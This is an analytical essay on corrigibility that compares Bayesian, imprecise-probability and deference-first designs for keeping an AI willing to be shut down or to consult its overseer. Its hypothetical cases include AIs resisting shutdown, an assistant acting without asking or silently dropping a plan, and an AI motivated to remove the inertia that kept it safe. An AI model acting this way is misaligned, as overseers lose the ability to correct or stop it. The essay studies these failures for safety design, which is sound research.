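None of this would matter much if the AI ended up with the right objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that instead wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what the colour is and then makes red paperclips. In a similar example from Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an AI has narrowed human happiness down to the effects of either an opiate or a stimulant. When people resist the opiate, it switches to the stimulant and still won't let them turn it off. Each AI learns all that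 its prior allows, but its prior excludes the true objective. Each would also resist changes to how it learns, because they would lead it to a different objective.

### What the two sides disagree about

In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell replied that the paperclip AI is certain of a very bad objective. He said this could happen only if someone gave it a prior that excluded the alternatives, and that an AI with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that an AI with an objective slightly different from the true one, which still gave people 99.9% of the possible value, would probably leave them far better off than their own efforts would.

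Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty. He thinks that by then, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would have led to an average objective far from human values.

Defenders of the approach can also say that an AI whose prior includes the true objective, and which reasons well, is probably right when it concludes that shutdown would be bad. The remaining difficulty is writing a good prior, which is a problem for any AI that learns values. This seems correct, but it doesn't resolve the critics' concern. People want an off-switch largely to protect against having written the wrong prior, and uncertainty within that prior doesn't provide this protection. The uncertainty may still give people time to intervene if the AI has a lot left to learn when they notice the mistake.

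The argument is stronger against accepting shutdown than against handing over decisions. Shutdown is worth only 7 because people lose the AI's skills. If the AI kept working and submitted each plan for approval, a rational overseer who knew the right objective would approve the best plan, so people would lose nothing. The AI would then have a reason to act alone only if consulting her had a drawback or she might make a mistake.

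### Counting approvals

Replacing the AI's single prior with a credal set doesn't change the AI's choice in Arbital's example. Studying people is worth 9 and shutting down is worth 7 whichever of the two objectives is right, so resisting shutdown has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

A credal set might make more difference when the evidence is less conclusive. Suppose Alice either likes a certain kind of hotel or doesn't, and she approves a booking 90% of the time if it is good for her and 10% if it is bad. Each approval then multiplies the odds that such bookings are good by nine. The table shows the assistant's credence that they are good, treating the approvals as independent.

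| Approvals | Single prior of 0.5 | Set from 0.1 to 0.9 | Every credence strictly between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.988 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.9 to 0.999 | 0 to 1 |

A booking is again worth 60 if it is good and −40 if it is bad, and consulting Alice is free. With credence p that the booking is good, making it without asking is worth 100p − 40. Handing over is worth

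0.9 × 60p − 0.1 × 40(1 − p) = 58p − 4,

which is higher as long as p is below 6/7, or about 0.86. The assistant with a single prior of 0.5 therefore stops handing over after one approval. With the set from 0.1 to 0.9, a worst-case assistant stops after two, when even its lowest credence is above the limit. Booking is then better under every distribution, so maximality and E-admissibility no longer permit handing over either.

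An assistant with a single prior of 0.1 would also have stopped after two approvals, because every option that depends on Alice's taste does worst at the lowest credence. Lowering that starting credence prolongs deference only a little. The worst-case assistant stops consulting her after four approvals if its lowest credence starts at one in a thousand, and after eight if it starts at one in a million.

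### Credences that never move

The last column of the table stays the same no matter how many approvals Alice gives. Ten approvals multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, but the set includes a credence of one in 3.5 billion, which rises only to 0.5, and lower credences, which stay below 0.5.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Someone whose credal set includes every possible prior about the bias still has a credence in heads that runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. James Joyce, who presented a version of the case, accepts this result. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change their opinion.

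Joyce also suggested a remedy for people who don't share his view, which is to exclude priors that rule out some range of biases and priors under which heads is almost certain or almost impossible at the start. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. Suppose every remaining prior gives heads an initial probability between 0.2 and 0.8. One of them is the beta distribution with parameters 2,250 and 7,750, which treats the coin as if it had already landed heads 2,250 times in 10,000 tosses. It gives heads a probability of 0.225 at first and 0.25 after the 1,000 tosses. Other priors that respond slowly to evidence end up at every other value between 0.2 and 0.8, so the evidence never narrows that range.

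Learning is possible if the sum of the two parameters is limited, because this limits how much imaginary evidence a prior can contain. If the sum is at most 10, the range after the 1,000 tosses is about 0.497 to 0.503. Vallinder suggests that a limit on the ratio of the parameters would be enough, but that only limits the initial probability of heads, and the stubborn prior above satisfies a limit of four to one.

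The problem extends beyond coins. Joyce holds that a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. If so, almost no distribution is ruled out before any evidence arrives, and the set gives nearly every factual claim the full range from 0 to 1. Vallinder argues that a claim then keeps this range until the evidence logically settles it. This creates a difficulty for the main argument for giving an AI a credal set, which is that no single prior over human values is justified. If that is a reason to include two priors, it also seems to be a reason to include the stubborn ones.

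The effect of inertia on deference depends on the decision rule. With the full range of credences, the lower expectation is −40 for booking, −4 for handing over and 0 for doing nothing. A worst-case assistant therefore drops the idea without telling Alice, even after she has approved a thousand such bookings. An assistant that uses minimax regret hands over forever, because handing over falls short of the best option by at most 6, compared with 40 for booking and 60 for doing nothing. An assistant that follows Bewley's rule with handing over as its default also keeps deferring. These last two assistants would also be unaffected by a thousand refusals, so they would keep proposing hotels that Alice has always turned down.

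Inertia can even make an AI accept shutdown. In Arbital's example, if the evidence about people points to the right objective only 95% of the time, an AI that gives the two objectives equal credence values studying people at 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, so it resists shutdown. A worst-case AI with the full range of credences will be as undecided after studying people as it was before. It would then shut down anyway, having wasted 1 unit, so if it foresees this, it shuts down now.

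This AI accepts shutdown because of inertia, not because it trusts people more than itself. It could gain 1.5 under every distribution by committing itself to follow the evidence or by replacing its credal set with a single prior. An AI able to do either would therefore have a reason to remove the inertia that made it safe.

### Objectives that nobody observes

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a state of belief called near-ignorance, which was meant to combine extreme caution with the ability to learn. Let θ be the share of bookings of a given kind that Alice would welcome. A near-ignorant assistant has a large set of priors over θ, and the probability they give to her welcoming the next booking ranges from 0 to 1. But the set doesn't contain every prior over θ, so the range can still narrow as the assistant learns.

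In the best-known version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, an assistant that has seen Alice welcome k bookings out of n gives the next one a probability between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s),

where s is a constant that the designer chooses. If s is 2 and she has welcomed ten out of ten, the range is from 0.83 to 1.

This assumes that the assistant can see whether she welcomed each booking. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) is about latent variables, which nobody can observe directly. A patient's health is one example, because a doctor learns about it only through tests, which are sometimes wrong.

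Their theorem gives a condition on the likelihood, here the probability of the observations for each value of θ. If the observations would have been possible with θ at 0, and the likelihood is continuous there, the lower probability that Alice would welcome the next booking stays at 0. If the same two conditions hold with θ at 1, the upper probability stays at 1.

To see why, suppose Alice approves ten bookings in a row. If she wrongly approves one bad booking in ten, the probability that she would approve ten bad bookings in a row is one in ten billion. But a near-ignorance set contains priors that put so much weight on θ being close to 0 that ten mistakes are still a more probable explanation than a higher θ. Making her mistakes rarer doesn't help, because the set always contains a more extreme prior. Piatti and colleagues point out that neglecting a tiny error rate makes little difference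 with a single ordinary prior, but with a near-ignorance set it can determine whether any learning is possible.

An AI's objective fits this description. The assistant sees what Alice clicks, writes and pays for, but it never observes how much she values a booking. Even when she answers a direct question, the assistant gets only a report of her preference, and she might have misread the question.

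A near-ignorant assistant can't learn from an overseer who makes both kinds of mistake, but it can learn from one who never approves a bad booking. One approval from her rules out a θ of 0, and the range starts to narrow. She is the rational overseer of the off-switch theorem, to whom the assistant can always safely defer.

### Ways out of inertia

Any fix for inertia lets the assistant learn, and so brings back the problem of fully updated deference. The fixes differ in how soon the problem returns.

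The simplest option is a narrower credal set, such as the one from 0.1 to 0.9. Vallinder thinks people who want imprecise credences may have to accept that the choice of set is partly subjective. For a designer, this means that how long an assistant defers depends on a choice the evidence doesn't justify.

Another approach discards distributions that predicted the evidence badly. One version removes every distribution that gave the evidence a probability below a fixed threshold. But the result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and surprising evidence can eliminate every distribution.

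Alpha Cut updating uses a relative threshold instead. It removes every distribution that gave the evidence a probability less than α times the highest probability any distribution in the set gave it. The set therefore never becomes empty, and an assistant can start with every credence from 0 to 1 and still learn.

The assistant may learn too fast for a designer who wants it to defer. A higher α makes it discard more of the low credences that would have kept it deferring. With α at 0.75, one approval from Alice removes every credence below about 0.72, and conditioning then raises the rest to between 0.96 and 1. An assistant that began in complete ignorance therefore books without consulting her after a single approval, even though she is wrong a tenth of the time. With α at 0.2, the range after one approval is from 0.5 to 1, and a worst-case assistant keeps consulting her.

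Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, criticise Alpha Cut on other grounds. In their version, the agent trims its set separately for each event, which can produce inconsistent beliefs. After eight heads in nine tosses, an agent that started with a wide set gives heads a probability of at least 0.74 and tails a probability of at least 0.69. A milder kind of inertia can also return. If the agent starts in complete ignorance and a coin always lands heads, its range for heads is 0.75 to 1 after the first toss and hasn't changed by the two hundredth.

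They also compared agents that repeatedly bet on coins of unknown bias. The Alpha Cut agent did no better than one that used generalised conditioning, and when the coin was strongly biased, both earned less than an agent with a single flat prior. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis had earlier tested nine decision rules for credal sets on the same task in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. None did better than the single prior overall. The agents with credal sets were slower to use small samples, and either bet wrongly or declined to bet. They were also worse at avoiding net losses, because those that declined good bets had no earlier winnings to offset later losses.

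These experiments had no overseer. Hesitation would have been useful to an agent that could ask someone, and the lost winnings suggest how much an agent loses by hesitating when it can't.

Other proposals keep the whole set but add structure to it. Vallinder suggests weighting each distribution and updating the weights on the evidence, so that an agent can learn even if its range stays the same. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, constrains the credal set as a whole. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. These may well be better theories of belief, but an assistant whose decisions follow the weights will stop consulting Alice once the cautious distributions have little weight.

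### When behaviour cannot settle the objective

Some uncertainty about an objective might survive any amount of evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, because behaviour depends on both their goals and how well they pursue them. If Alice always turns down expensive hotels, she may dislike them and choose well, or love them and always choose badly. She may also have no preferences and act out of habit. They showed that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one.

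Later results are more encouraging, but they assume a particular model of how people choose. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch showed that if a person's choices are noisy in a known way, observing her in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her reward function up to a constant. This assumption rules out the Alice who always chooses badly.

Uncertainty that never goes away doesn't make an AI with a single prior defer forever. Arbital explains that once such an AI has nothing more to learn, it acts on the average objective. If Alice will turn down the hotel whether she hates it or secretly loves it, the assistant already knows her answer. Handing the decision to her is then the same as doing nothing, and the assistant learns nothing from it about what is good for her.

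A credal set can keep the assistant deferring in such a case. Suppose Alice approves with probability 2/3 whether the booking is good or bad, and the assistant's credence that it is good runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Handing over then falls short of the best option by at most 13.3, while booking can fall short by 20 and doing nothing by 40. Minimax regret therefore favours handing over. This is not a good reason to defer, because Alice's answer helps only as a random choice, and a coin with the same odds would work just as well.

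The case is different when past behaviour can't settle a question but the overseer's next decision can. As before, suppose a standard room is worth either 9 or 1 to Alice, and the waiting list for a suite or a hostel is worth 5 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the room is also worth 5 on average, but letting her choose between the room and the waiting list is worth (9 + 5)/2 = 7. A thousand earlier choices among guaranteed outcomes wouldn't reduce this benefit, because they fit both possibilities equally well. The benefit would shrink only once the assistant had also seen her make choices involving risk.

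### Designs that put deference first

An AI can be designed to keep deferring however much it has learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five utility functions, ranked by importance. They reward waiting for a human's decision, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The AI maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the other four.

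The function for deference gives 1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off. Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights, and let the task be worth at most B in either direction. The AI always waits if

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

In the hotel case, B is 60, and weights of 450, 300, 260, 250 and 1 satisfy this. If the assistant acts alone, it loses 900 on deference and could gain at most 520 + 250 + 120 = 890 on truthfulness, side effects and the task. It therefore waits, no matter how sure it is that Alice would like the hotel.

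The paper proves that under this and two similar conditions, an AI in a one-round game always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes or lacks information that the AI has. To guarantee that deferring does any good, the paper also assumes that the human switches the AI off whenever the action has a lower expected value than stopping, and that stopping is not harmful on average.

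A further theorem shows that when an AI has learned its utility functions imperfectly, the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the error. The abstract describes this as a mean squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error in any possible situation, which is much harder to limit. An AI could be accurate on average and still misjudge what counts as waiting in a rare emergency.

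The extension to many rounds requires certain safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. Here γ is the discount factor, which measures how much the AI values the next round compared with this one. One of the margins is at most α₄, which is less than a quarter of that total, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An AI that cares so little about the next round has little reason to protect its future anyway. The theorem doesn't cover the patient agents that Thornley's results make most worrying.

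The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever violate these conditions. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Benavoli and colleagues, by contrast, give absolute priority only to the shutdown instruction. They assume it is simple enough for people to give without error, so human mistakes affect only the AI's choice among options that comply equally well. They also assume that the surroundings can cope when the AI stops, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They leave building such a system to future work.

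Their results on handing over still apply to the AI's other decisions, where uncertainty matters as before. Once this AI is sure what Alice wants, it may book hotels without asking her, but it will still shut down when she tells it to. The AI with five utility functions would keep asking about every hotel, no matter how long it had known her or how busy she was.

Both designs still require something to be specified correctly. The AI can be wrong about what counts as waiting for a decision or as an instruction to shut down, and it may then resist correction on that point. This is probably a smaller risk than being wrong about everything people value, because "stop when told" is much easier to define and test.
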